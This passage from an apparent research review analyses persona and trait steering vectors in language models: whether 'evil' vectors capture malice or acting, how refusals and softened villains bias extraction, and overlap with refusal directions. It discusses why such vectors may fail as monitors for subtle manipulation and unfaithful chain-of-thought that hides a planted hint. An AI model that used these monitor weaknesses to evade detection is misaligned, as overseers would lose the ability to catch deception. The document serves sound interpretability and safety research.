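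A model can also start acting without being instructed to. In the default assistant setting, the same Gemma feature fired in 23% of samples where the user expressed stress and 16% of samples where the user expressed anger. If an evil vector contains much of this component, its score could rise in an emotional conversation without malice.

Lu and colleagues provide evidence that distance from the assistant differs from malice. They assigned Qwen 3 32B one of 275 roles, asked it an unrelated question, and then made a harmful request, such as asking for ransomware strategies. The model gave harmful second answers more often when its first answer was further from the assistant, but the correlation was only moderate. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful answers.

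On this view, the usual evil vector combines malice with distance from the model's default persona. A demon and an angel are both far from that persona, so contrasting them should remove most of the distance and leave the malice. Roles also differ in more than distance. In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) could distinguish even the vectors for a mergers lawyer and a professor of corporate law.

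### The same trait under different personas

If a trait vector captured only the concept, it should be the same whichever character the model plays during extraction. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* tests this by re-extracting trait vectors after prompting the model to adopt a persona. The same trait, such as assertiveness, was represented differently under different personas, and the differences were consistent across traits and personas. Differences between the vectors were associated with differences in how the model behaved under steering and in how well probes worked (a probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from the model's activations).

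On the performance view, the extracted vector should change between default mode and role-play. Suppose a researcher contrasts an assertive pirate with a timid one. Both responses depart from the assistant, so most of the acting cancels in the contrast. In default mode, one of the two prompts may depart from the assistant more than the other, which would leave some acting in the vector. The vectors would then differ even if the model represented assertiveness identically in both settings.

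But the same result would follow if the concept varied with the persona. Assertiveness in a pirate may involve threats, while in a librarian it may mean calmly repeating a rule, and the model could represent these differently. The two characters also use different vocabulary. Comparing the vectors doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Extracting each vector from several matched pairs of characters would help, because the researcher could see how much of the difference remains when acting and vocabulary are balanced.

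Both explanations pose the same practical problem for monitoring. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* concludes that probes and steering vectors may degrade as a model moves away from the standard assistant, which is where monitoring most needs to be robust. Even if a vector is accurate for the default assistant it was extracted from, it may be unreliable once the model has drifted.

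### Different vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that a model's behaviour under steering isn't enough to establish what the steering vector represents. "Non-identifiable" means that several different vectors would produce the same observations.

Their argument concerns the logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next token. For a small push, the effect of steering at layer $\ell$ is approximately

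$$o(x,v,\alpha) \approx o(x,0,0) + \alpha\,J_\ell(x)\,v$$

Here $o$ is the vector of logits for prompt $x$, and the matrix $J_\ell(x)$ says how much each logit changes when the activation changes slightly. Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that the network is smooth enough for this approximation, that the prompts are varied enough for different values of the trait to produce distinguishable activations, and that steering can affect the output at all. Now take a vector $v_0$ that the later layers ignore, so that $J_\ell(x)v_0 = 0$. Then

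$$J_\ell(x)(v+v_0) = J_\ell(x)v$$

and $v$ and $v+v_0$ have the same effect on the logits. Any multiple of $v_0$ works equally well, so there are infinitely many such vectors, and most of them point in a different direction from $v$.

The proof requires a direction that the later layers ignore, but the listed assumptions don't guarantee that one exists. A model's vocabulary is much larger than its residual stream, so the logits could in principle respond to every direction. The matrix also changes with the prompt, so the later layers must ignore the same $v_0$ for every prompt, or the two vectors will behave differently on some of them. The result also holds only for pushes small enough for the linear approximation, and persona steering often uses large ones.

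To estimate how many directions matter, Venkatesh and Kurapath collected activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-3B over 200 prompts. They found noticeable variation along about 60 of 4,096 directions in Llama and between 116 and 139 of 2,048 in Qwen. They acknowledge that they haven't proved that the directions with little variation are the ones the later layers ignore. If they took one activation per prompt, the counts couldn't have exceeded 200.

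Their behavioural tests covered formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They made each vector by averaging differences over 50 pairs of prompts, added random vectors at right angles to it, and had classifiers score the steered text. Adding the random vectors changed the scores by an average of about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, both small enough to count as negligible under their cutoff of 0.2.

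They also compared each vector with one from principal component analysis. The two had similar effects, although their cosine similarity ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. They find the lowest value, for sentiment in Llama, the most striking. But two vectors pointing in largely opposite directions would also give similar scores if neither moved sentiment much.

For formality in Qwen, steering moved the logits by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by a further 40.9, so the later layers evidently did not ignore the added vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the logits even more. In Qwen, the change from adding the perpendicular vector was between 0.67 and 0.73 times as large as the change from this replacement.

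That ratio is weak evidence, because two unrelated vectors of equal length $r$ are about $\sqrt{2}\,r$ apart, while adding a perpendicular vector of length $r$ moves the original by only $r$. If the later layers responded equally to every direction, the ratio would be about 0.71. Llama's ratios, between 0.47 and 0.68, are below this and so are stronger evidence of insensitivity. Overall, the experiments support the claim that many different vectors give about the same trait score even though the model's outputs differ, which is weaker than the claim the proof supports.

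The weaker claim is still important because researchers usually rely on trait scores to validate a persona vector. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* similarly reports that making the vectors for different traits orthogonal removed their geometric overlap but barely changed the model's behaviour.

Suppose the later layers in the worked example ignore the acting axis. The vectors (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0) would then steer equally well, but as monitors they would give the harmless pirate scores of 1 and 0, respectively. The researcher could not tell from successful steering which vector to use, or justify calling either one "the" evil direction. Zeng and colleagues similarly caution that successful steering with their own vectors does not make a vector the unique or complete representation of a trait.

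None of this favours the performance view in particular. For a given set of responses, the difference between the averages is a definite vector, but what it represents remains uncertain. That uncertainty applies equally to the claim that the vector represents acting.

### Whether the shared component could be the concept

A good reply to the performance view is that a component that appears across many personas need not be a by-product of acting, because the personas may share the concept itself. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which of two tasks Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B would choose. They found a direction that tracked the models' preferences as they shifted across prompts and situations. They learned this direction from choices between tasks, without contrasting "be X" with "be not-X", so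 a difference in acting is an unlikely explanation. However, a shared direction may be easier to find for preference than for malice, because every character has preferences but few are evil.

The extracted direction may also depend on persona because the model represents the concept differently in different personas. If a model has no single representation of assertiveness, a vector extracted from its default mode can accurately represent assertiveness in the assistant, but it would be a mistake to expect it to work for every character. This interpretation answers the objection that the vector is contaminated, but it is incompatible with the stronger claim that extraction finds one direction for the concept wherever it occurs.

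The line between acting and not acting is also less clear than the three axes suggest. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), which discusses how to individuate minds in language models, describes the helpful assistant as a "privileged persona" that the model adopts. On that account, every response is given in some role, and the acting axis only measures distance from the role that training has reinforced most. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) similarly ask whether a persona changes only what the model writes or also its internal representation of what is true. In their example, a model playing Darwin in 1882 denies all knowledge of DNA.

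If unrequested malice is the model slipping into a malicious character, it may carry the same acting component as a requested performance. In the worked example, it would then lie at (1, 1, 0) rather than (1, 0, 0) and score 2 on the ordinary evil vector, against 1 for the harmless pirate. The vector's mixture of evil and acting would therefore help detection. In a pilot with 12 emotional prompts, Danilov and colleagues found that Llama's immersive feature was inactive in the first turn but reached role-play levels by the fourth, although nobody had assigned a role. A model that deceives a user while otherwise remaining the ordinary assistant might show no such shift, so comparisons between instructed and spontaneous deception matter a great deal to this dispute.

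## When a model refuses or softens an undesirable role

Safety training discourages chat models from playing certain characters, such as cruel or deceitful ones. The eliciting prompt usually asks for the undesirable character, but when the trait is a desirable one such as honesty, the suppressing prompt does. If the model always refuses, one side of the subtraction has no examples, and if it refuses often, the few examples left may not be typical. The model may also comply but play a milder or mistaken version of the character.

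A researcher will notice an empty set of responses at once, because there is nothing to average, and can see frequent refusals in the pass rate. A softened villain is much harder to spot, because the responses can pass the judge filter and yield a vector that looks like any other.

### No examples at all

Zeng and colleagues ran the persona-vector pipeline on 53 traits in two open-weight chat models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Seventeen of the traits describe how a clinician might treat a patient, such as empathy or over-familiarity. Nineteen are generic, including evil, sarcasm and the Big Five personality traits. Eight concern teaching young children, and nine concern agents that carry out tasks.

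They labelled each trait using two numbers. The baseline $B$ is the average trait score, from 0 to 100, without steering. The gain $\Delta$ is the average rise in that score when they steer at $\alpha = 2.5$, the strongest setting they tried. A trait is

- natural if $B \ge 70$ and $\Delta \le 10$, so the model already shows it and steering adds little;
- steerable if $B < 70$ and $\Delta \ge 10$, and the score tends to rise with steering strength in at least one layer;
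- intractable if $B < 70$ and $\Delta \le 10$, or if the pipeline gives no usable signal.

| Group | Traits | Qwen3-8B (steerable / natural / intractable) | gpt-oss-20b (steerable / natural / intractable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| Generic | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
| Teaching children | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agent | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

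The generic counts for gpt-oss-20b add up to only 18 because its refusals left no evil vector to test. In Qwen3-8B, evil is one of the 16 steerable generic traits, so the missing vector depends on how gpt-oss-20b responds to the role, not on the concept or the questions alone.

The other six intractable traits seem to have failed in a different way. The pipeline apparently produced vectors for them, but steering with those vectors barely changed the score. Calling both these traits and evil intractable hides whether the model refused to write the examples or wrote examples that gave a weak vector.

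### What a failed extraction measures

Zeng and colleagues argue that post-training largely determines which behaviours a model shows by default, which it keeps in reserve and which it refuses. They therefore treat such a failure as evidence about that training when the same procedure succeeds for another trait. More generic traits are natural in gpt-oss-20b than in Qwen3-8B, and more are intractable. They suggest that gpt-oss-20b's post-training more strongly encouraged some dispositions and discouraged others.

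On this account, the pipeline measures the model's willingness to play the role as well as the concept. That is a reasonable use of the pipeline only if the failure comes from post-training. This use doesn't require deciding whether a successful vector represents evil or acting.

Their best evidence concerns the clinician traits. A psychologist who had not seen the steering results marked seven of the 17 as desirable. The same six traits were natural in both models, and all six were among those seven. None of the ten undesirable traits was natural. So the models' default manner is close to what this psychologist would want. (The remaining desirable trait was an exploratory stance, which the psychologist wanted only in moderation.)

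This supports the claim about defaults but provides little evidence about failed extraction. Most of the undesirable clinician traits were steerable, which means both models could play an over-diagnosing or overly intimate clinician well enough to produce a working vector. Post-training had made those behaviours rare without making the models refuse to act them out.

Most traits can also be labeled without extracting vectors. Zeng and colleagues propose a quick screen that labels a trait natural if the baseline is at least 70, intractable if the model refuses to write examples, and steerable otherwise. It agreed with the full procedure on 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b. The screen saves computing time, but its agreement with the full procedure also means that the labels mostly reflect how the model behaves without steering.

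The wording of the prompt matters too. For this trait, the system prompt begins by telling the model that it is "an evil assistant". A model might refuse that phrase but still write the same examples if the prompt described the behaviour without using the word "evil". The empty set is therefore good evidence that gpt-oss-20b won't play the role when asked in those words, but weaker evidence about malice in general.

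A trait can also be labelled natural when steering fails, because the definition puts no lower limit on $\Delta$. In gpt-oss-20b, steering towards humour lowered the humour score by an average of 27.4 points, yet humour is still labelled natural. The vector may point the wrong way, or steering may have damaged the text. In either case, the result would be weak evidence about what the model learned in post-training.

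The difference between the two models has other possible explanations. The models come from different families and differ in size, and Zeng and colleagues did not run the pipeline on either model before post-training. They acknowledge these confounds and call the contrast exploratory. Another problem is that gpt-oss-20b scored all the responses, including its own. Zeng and colleagues compared its scores with GPT-4.1-mini's on text from a third model and got similar curves for evil, hallucination and sycophancy, but that check can't show whether gpt-oss-20b grades its own writing differently. The labels also depend somewhat on the cutoff for $\Delta$, since moving it between 5 and 15 changed up to ten labels per model. Moving the cutoff for $B$ between 65 and 75 changed none.

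Nor does an empty set show that gpt-oss-20b has no usable direction for evil, since a vector from its fine-tuned relative still worked.

### A few examples, and unusual ones

Frequent refusals probably do more than add random noise, because a model is more likely to play along when the question is mild. For example, it is more likely to advise someone to keep the cash from a lost wallet than to advise someone to poison a rival.

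Selective refusal upsets the subtraction in a way that the toy calculation in the previous section left out. Subtracting the averages cancels the topics of the questions only if both sides contain the same mix of questions. Suppose there are $Q$ questions, every response to the suppressing prompt passes the filter, and a share $p_q$ of the responses to the eliciting prompt passes for question $q$. Then question $q$ makes up a share $w_q = p_q / \sum_j p_j$ of the surviving examples of the trait, and the vector is

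$$v_\ell = \sum_q w_q\,(h_q^+ - h_q^-) \;+\; \sum_q \Big(w_q - \frac{1}{Q}\Big)\, h_q^-$$

where $h_q^+$ and $h_q^-$ are the average activations for question $q$ under the eliciting and suppressing prompts. The first sum is a weighted average of the contrasts we want. The second contains no trait at all. It measures the difference between the questions the model was willing to answer in character and the full set of questions, and it disappears only if the differences in pass rate have nothing to do with topic.

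Suppose there are only two questions, one about a wallet and one about poison, and the model plays the evil role 80% of the time for the wallet and 10% of the time for the poison. The wallet question then makes up 89% of the evil examples but only 50% of the good ones. The "evil" vector would point partly towards wallets and away from poison, so a monitor using it would be biased towards flagging wallets over poison.

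Sun and Zhang's rule of keeping or dropping responses in pairs would remove the second sum, provided both responses in a pair answer the same question. The first sum would still give most of its weight to the questions the model answered in role, so the result would describe petty malice better than serious malice.

Assigning a persona can change how often a model refuses. In *Persistent Personas* (2025), models with an assigned persona were initially more likely than the same models without one to refuse harmless requests and to comply with harmful ones. So refusals may remove some harmless questions from the sample too, and a researcher can't predict the final mix just from which questions seem dangerous.

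*Neural Transparency* directly suggests that refusals damage the vectors. The researchers had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write 400 responses for each of eight traits, half under each kind of prompt. They filtered the two sets of responses separately with a cutoff score of 50, then tested each vector on 25 system prompts graded from 1 to 5 for the trait. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in persona scores that the intended trait level accounts for.

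| Traits | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Empathy, sociality, formality, funniness, toxicity | 0.73 to 0.90 |
| Sycophancy, encouraging | 0.56 to 0.57 |
| Hallucination | 0.34 |

The researchers suggest that safety mechanisms made the vectors for safety-relevant traits less accurate. They had filtered out refusals, but a higher refusal rate would have left fewer examples, which may have made the vectors less faithful. This explanation is a conjecture, and it fits the pattern across traits poorly. Toxicity is the trait a safety-trained model should be least likely to perform, yet it is in the group with the best fit. Being encouraging, which should not trigger refusals, fit about as badly as sycophancy.

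They also suggest another explanation for the hallucination result, that the behaviour is complicated and hard to produce on request. A low $R^2$ could also come from bad test prompts rather than a bad vector. Claude Haiku wrote the graded system prompts, and it is easier to write a prompt for a moderately formal chatbot than for one that hallucinates at level 3 out of 5.

A better test would start with a trait that the model readily role-plays, such as empathy, and discard some of the examples. Discarding them at random would show the effect of a smaller sample. Discarding the same number from the responses to the most emotional questions would imitate selective refusal, and any extra loss of accuracy would be due to which examples remained.

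### Softened and mistaken villains

Models can also agree to play a villain and then not be very villainous. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, measured this on 800 characters from fiction, with 200 at each of four moral levels: paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. The prompt told the model that it was an expert actor and gave it a profile of the character and a scene to continue. Another model then listed everything out of character in the response and rated each lapse from 1 to 5 for severity. The score was

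$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T$$

where $D$ is the total of the severity ratings, $D_m$ is the highest single rating, and $T$ is the number of turns the character speaks, which compensates for the extra chances to slip up in a longer dialogue.

Average fidelity across all the models fell from 3.21 for paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The decline was about the same whether the prompt used the first or the third person. Letting the models reason before answering didn't help, since fidelity for villains averaged 2.59 without reasoning and 2.57 with it.

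The largest drop, 0.43, came between flawed but good characters and egoists. The further drop from egoists to villains was only 0.09. If models were mainly avoiding dangerous content, we would expect the larger drop at villains, who actively try to hurt people, since a model can play a convincing egoist without doing anything a safety policy forbids. Selfishness is apparently enough to worsen the performance, so the problem could affect vectors for fairly ordinary unpleasant traits as well as for evil.

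Yi and colleagues also describe how models misplay villains. In their main example, two cunning rulers from a fantasy story try to outwit each other. Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning switched on, wrote a shouting match with insults and physical threats. GLM-4.6 wrote a tense conversation full of smiles and veiled provocations, which suited the characters much better. Yi and colleagues conclude that models often replace manipulation with crude aggression, possibly because safety training penalises deceptive language more than anger.

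That conclusion is based on a qualitative reading of the outputs, and the trait scores give it little support. Negative traits had an average penalty of 3.41, slightly higher than the 3.23 for neutral traits and 3.16 for positive ones. Among villains, those described as manipulative averaged 3.39, while the few described as loyal averaged 3.74. Four of the five worst-played villains were described as manipulative, but so were three of the five best-played ones.

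General chat ability did not predict success in these roles. GLM-4.6 played villains best but ranked tenth on Arena, a leaderboard based on users' preferences between chatbots. Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning tied for first on Arena but came fourteenth for villains. Across all 18 entries, the published scores give a rank correlation of about −0.02. These were all strong models with similar Arena scores, so the correlation is little evidence about weaker ones. The Claude models placed low, which Yi and colleagues take as a sign that strict safety training harms villain role-play, but DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max placed below all of them.

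A comparison within one model family gives better evidence about the cause. Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, tested OLMo-3.1-32B before and after DPO, the preference training that also came just before the drop in evil steering in OLMo-3-7B. Before DPO, fidelity was 15.88 for moral characters and 13.44 for immoral ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. After DPO it was 16.67 for moral characters and 7.01 for immoral ones. The model had been able to play these characters, so its poor performance afterwards looks like a loss of willingness more than a lack of competence. (It could also be a change of habit, if the model now writes everyone as slightly nicer without anything resembling a refusal.)

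Jun and colleagues also found that, across their five open-weight models, the portrayal of personality traits such as extraversion held up fairly well as they added immoral characters to a scene. The portrayal of motivations, especially the character's goals and morality, deteriorated most. Switching only one of these value-laden parts of a profile between moral and immoral moved the score about half as far as rewriting the whole profile.

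This pattern is awkward for contrastive extraction because evil is usually defined by motive. A softened villain may keep the sinister voice but lose the intention to harm. This is similar to the weak performance in the three-axis example, which produced a direction that represented acting more than malice.

Qwen3-8B shows that softening need not prevent extraction. Jun and colleagues gave it a fidelity score of 11.39 for moral characters and 6.39 for immoral ones, yet Zeng and colleagues found that evil was steerable in the same model. The precondition view predicts this result. But a vector that mostly encodes sinister vocabulary might also raise an evil score, so the result doesn't rule out the performance view.

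There is also some evidence that a model only partly adopts an evil role internally. Gilg and colleagues used their preference probe on Gemma 3 27B as it processed ready-made answers to harmful requests and to harmless requests on the same topics. By default, the probe scored the harmless answers 4.52 higher. With a prompt assigning an evil persona, it scored the harmful ones higher, but only by 1.15. The model may adopt the villain's preferences weakly, or the probe, which they trained on the default assistant's choices, may be less accurate for other characters.

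### What this could do to a "manipulative" direction

Neither role-play benchmark involved extracting vectors, so this example is an inference. Suppose a model responds with threats and insults when prompted to be manipulative, and with calm, polite and honest answers when prompted to suppress manipulation. The judge may accept many of the hostile responses, because threatening someone is one way to control them. The subtraction would then yield a direction that runs mostly from politeness to hostility, with some manipulation mixed in.

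Such a vector would pass the usual checks, because steering with it would make the model more coercive and the judge would score the output higher for manipulation. It could still fail badly as a monitor. Safety work most needs to detect subtle manipulation, such as flattering a user into a bad decision. A response that does this sounds much more like the polite responses than the threatening ones, so its projection might be low, while an honest but angry reply might have a high one.

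The inference depends on how well the benchmark results apply to the persona pipeline. The benchmarks ask a model to play characters with long profiles in a particular scene, while the pipeline asks it to show a single trait when answering everyday questions, which may be easier. A model that can't sustain the role of a scheming queen may still be able to write one manipulative paragraph about a friend's job offer. A researcher could check whether the vector captures deceit by projecting two new sets of text onto it, one containing calm deceit and the other honest anger. If the angry text scores higher, the vector tracks anger more than deceit.

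### Overlap between persona vectors and refusal

Even when the filter removes every outright refusal, a persona vector may still be related to refusal. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in three chat models. Preventative steering means adding a trait's vector to the activations while fine-tuning the model on text that shows the trait, then removing the vector. Because the vector already supplies the trait during training, the weights need to change less to produce it.

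Researchers extracted vectors for sycophancy and hallucination with the original pipeline and measured how steering with them affected refusals. One measure was the attack success rate on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. A lower rate means the model resists more of them.

| Model | Attack success without steering | Attack success with strongest steering | Hallucination score with strongest steering |
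|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0 |

The hallucination vector, which was meant to stop the models from learning to hallucinate, did much more to preserve their refusals. Most of the change in attack success occurred at less than half the maximum steering strength, when the hallucination scores were all still above 96. But even under strong steering, the two Qwen models complied with roughly 25% to 43% of unsafe prompts on a second test set, XSTest.

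The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. Attack success rose from 8.2% to 11.9% in Llama, fell from 20% to 14% in the smaller Qwen model, and stayed at 48% in the larger one. Tang and colleagues conclude that persona vectors "may be partly entangled" with refusal behaviour, and the data don't support a much stronger claim.

Part of the effect probably comes from the training data. Without any steering, Llama's attack success rate was 61% after fine-tuning on the hallucination examples, against 8% after fine-tuning on the sycophancy examples. The hallucination data seem to weaken refusals by themselves, so a vector that weakened the effects of this training in general would also protect refusals. The small change in the hallucination scores seems to be only weak evidence against this explanation, because the scores started close to 100, where a sizeable weakening of the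 trait could go unnoticed. Fine-tuning with a random vector of the same length would help to test the explanation, but the audit doesn't include that control, and every data point comes from a single run.

If the overlap is real, it may have a cause other than failed role-play. One of Zeng and colleagues' hallucination questions asks for the main points of Einstein's unpublished paper on telepathy. A model told to hallucinate invents some points, while a model told not to says it can't provide them. The contrast therefore runs from declining to answering, even if the model plays both roles perfectly. The vector would then be related to refusal because of what the trait means, which could explain why hallucination had a larger effect than sycophancy.

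Trait vectors can overlap with refusal even when they are extracted without role-play. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found this overlap in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They extracted the vectors from multiple-choice answers that the models did not have to write. Overlap alone is therefore not evidence that refused or reluctant role-play contaminated a persona vector.

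The overlap between a persona vector and a refusal direction can be modest even where we would expect it to be large. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) compared a persona vector for being compliant with a refusal direction, which was the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. The cosine similarity was −0.28 in Qwen2.5-7B and −0.18 in Llama-3.1-8B. Comparisons with a random direction all gave absolute values below 0.05, so the relationship is real. But "compliant" is close to the opposite of "refuses", so the cosine might have been near −1.

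The refusal direction has the same weakness as the persona vectors, because the harmful and harmless requests differ in subject as well as in whether the model refuses them. An evil vector could overlap with the refusal direction just because both involve harmful topics. To test whether refusals during extraction add to this overlap, a researcher could build the evil vector twice from one model, with and without the refused responses, and compare how much each version overlaps with the refusal direction. Rewording the eliciting prompt so that the model refuses less often would give a third version to compare.

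Refusal may involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes 11 categories of refusal, each with its own direction. Refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals where the model lacked an ability or the request was unclear. Refusing to play a murderer and refusing to invent Einstein's views on telepathy may therefore involve different directions, and subtracting one from a persona vector could leave the other in place.

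## Weaker and stronger models

Qwen3-8B played the evil role that the larger gpt-oss-20b refused, so a larger model does not always give the researcher more to work with. It is still natural to expect better directions from more capable models, because they should write more convincing characters. Whether they do give better directions depends on what "reliable" means. Researchers have measured at least four different things:

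- elicitation: the prompt gets the model to show the trait;
- stability: different wordings or formats of the prompt give similar vectors;
- steering: adding the vector changes behaviour as intended;
- agreement: vectors from related settings, such as different datasets, point the same way.

A model can yield vectors that steer it well but are unstable across prompt formats. The evil vectors from OLMo-3-7B all steered it even though they changed a lot with the format, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues found similarly low cosine similarities between vectors from different formats in Apertus-8B. These two models are almost the same size, so comparing them can't show whether stability improves with capability, and there is little other evidence.

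### Eliciting the trait

*Profile-LLM* (Dai, Shie et al., 2025) tested how well prompts bring out the Big Five personality traits in eight chat models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each test question describes a situation and offers four responses, two of which a person with the trait would tend to choose. A language model rephrased each question, and the model under test scored a point only if it chose a trait option in both versions.

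They compared four kinds of prompt. The first describes the trait in wording from a psychological questionnaire, and the second is a character portrait that GPT-3.5 wrote. The third is a detailed profile of a person, refined over many rounds to raise Llama-3.1-8B's score. For the fourth, they repeated the refinement for each of the other models. The table averages the scores over the five traits.

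| Model | No prompt | Description | Portrait | Profile refined for Llama-3.1-8B | Profile refined for this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
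| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.83 | (same profile) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Within the Gemma and Llama families, ready-made prompts have less effect on smaller models. In Gemma-3-1B, every prompt lowered the score for every trait. Dai and colleagues then told the model in one line to choose the option that shows the trait, and the average score fell from 0.57 to 0.37. They conclude that the model can follow instructions but does not understand personality.

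I don't think the experiment supports that conclusion.

A model that picked options at random would score about 0.25, because it would have to choose a trait option twice. Llama-3.2-1B scores close to that with no prompt. Gemma-3-1B's score falls towards chance, as we would expect if the extra text confused it.

Model size only partly explains these scores. Mistral-7B did worse than Llama-3.2-3B with both the description and the portrait, although it has more than twice as many parameters. Wording can matter as much as size. In Gemma-3-27B, the portrait raised neuroticism only from 0.32 to 0.41, while the description raised it to 0.92. A researcher who had tried only the portrait might have concluded that the model couldn't act anxious.

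Dai and colleagues recorded no activations, and their models only had to pick an answer. Writing a convincing anxious paragraph is probably harder, so a model that fails this test is a poor candidate for the persona pipeline. But extraction can still work in models with only one or two billion parameters. Chia, Wong and Pan (2026), in *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, extracted vectors for harmful ways of responding to people in crisis from Qwen2.5-1.5B. Steering with several of these vectors at once made the model's responses significantly more harmful.

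### How trait selection hides failures

Judging by the published counts, elicitation almost never fails in larger models. Of the 240 traits Lu and colleagues started with, 239 survived selection in Gemma 2 27B, and all 240 survived in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

But the selection rule was very lenient. Lu and colleagues kept a trait if at least ten prompt pairs gave trait scores 50 or more points apart. They wrote only five pairs of system prompts per trait, so they must have counted each combination of a prompt pair and one of the 240 questions separately, for a total of 1,200. If each combination had an independent 2% chance of producing the required gap, a trait would still pass more than 99.9% of the time. A model that managed the trait on 2% of attempts and one that managed it on 95% would both count as successes.

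The rule suited the goal of mapping as many traits as possible, but it can't show which model performs traits more reliably, because it discards failed attempts before anyone counts them. The gap also depends on both prompts. A model that is calm by default can meet the rule for calmness only if it sometimes manages to act agitated when told to, so whether the rule keeps "calm" depends partly on how well the model plays the opposite.

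The counts for roles differ more. Lu and colleagues used 275 roles and computed up to two vectors for each, one for full and one for partial performances, so the maximum was 550. They obtained 448 in Gemma, 463 in Qwen and only 377 in Llama, the largest model. Llama may have failed at more roles, or it may equally have played many roles so completely that fewer than ten partial performances were left to average. We would need the share of each model's responses in each category to tell which.

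Some evidence favours the second explanation. When Lu and colleagues steered the models away from their default persona, Llama was the most likely to take on another identity. It split about evenly between human and nonhuman identities, while Gemma more often took on nonhuman ones and Qwen most often claimed to be human. These differences seem to come from how each developer trained its model, and they don't correspond to model size.

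### Agreement between vectors

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, gave three chat models multiple-choice questions with a planted hint at a wrong answer. The hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, a block of metadata, a clue about the grading or an unethical insider tip. If a model follows the hint without mentioning it in its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), that reasoning misrepresents how it reached the answer. For each kind of hint, the researchers averaged the activations over responses that mentioned it and subtracted the average over responses that did not.

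The study compares vectors that come from the models' own writing, but it doesn't test role-play, because nobody told these models to play a part. In Gemma-3 12B, the vectors for the professor, the metadata and the insider tip had cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another, and only the grading vector pointed in a different direction. The vectors in Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3.5 9B showed no consistent alignment, and one pair in the 4B model had a cosine similarity of −0.84.

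That may not show that larger models represent the behaviour in a more unified way, because each vector came from a different layer, between 3 and 33 in the 4B model and between 7 and 41 in the 12B model. Nguyen and colleagues chose these layers with probes that had badly overfitted their training data. They also built a second set of vectors from template responses they supplied, using one middle layer per model. The average cosine was then 0.88 in both the smallest model (4B) and the largest (12B), and 0.71 in the 9B model.

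The second set changed both the layer and the source of the text, so we can't say which change removed the difference. The templates may also have shared wording across hints, which would make the vectors more similar in any model. For the professor hint, the researchers compared the vector from a model's own writing with the vector from supplied text, using the same model and layer for both. The cosine was 0.80 in the 12B model, 0.26 in the 4B model and −0.01 in the 9B model, so the two vectors nearly matched in the largest model. Weaker models may have written less typical examples. However, the 4B comparison used layer 3, and very early layers gave badly aligned vectors elsewhere in the study.

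The 12B model is also not clearly the most capable of the three. Without hints, Qwen-3.5 9B correctly answered 73% of the questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while Gemma-3 12B answered 34% and Gemma-3 4B answered 28%. If we ranked the models by this score instead of by size, the apparent steady improvement from small to large would disappear.

Steering worked reliably only in Gemma-3 12B, where it raised the share of responses that mentioned the professor hint by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on BBH and 6 on GPQA. Nguyen and colleagues added steering vectors of the same absolute length in every model, and these may have been smaller relative to the typical activation in some models than in others. In the 12B model, vectors found by direct optimisation worked about as well as those found by subtraction, even though the two kinds were almost at right angles, so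 vectors that steer well don't necessarily point in similar directions.

### Steering across families and sizes

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison, covering up to 36 models from 14 families, with about 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Its three methods do not include the persona pipeline. Two of them, function vectors and task vectors, compress worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, into a vector. The researcher then inserts the vector into a prompt without examples and checks whether the model can still do the task.

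The table shows the share of model–task combinations in which the vector recovered at least a given fraction of the accuracy the model reached with five worked examples.

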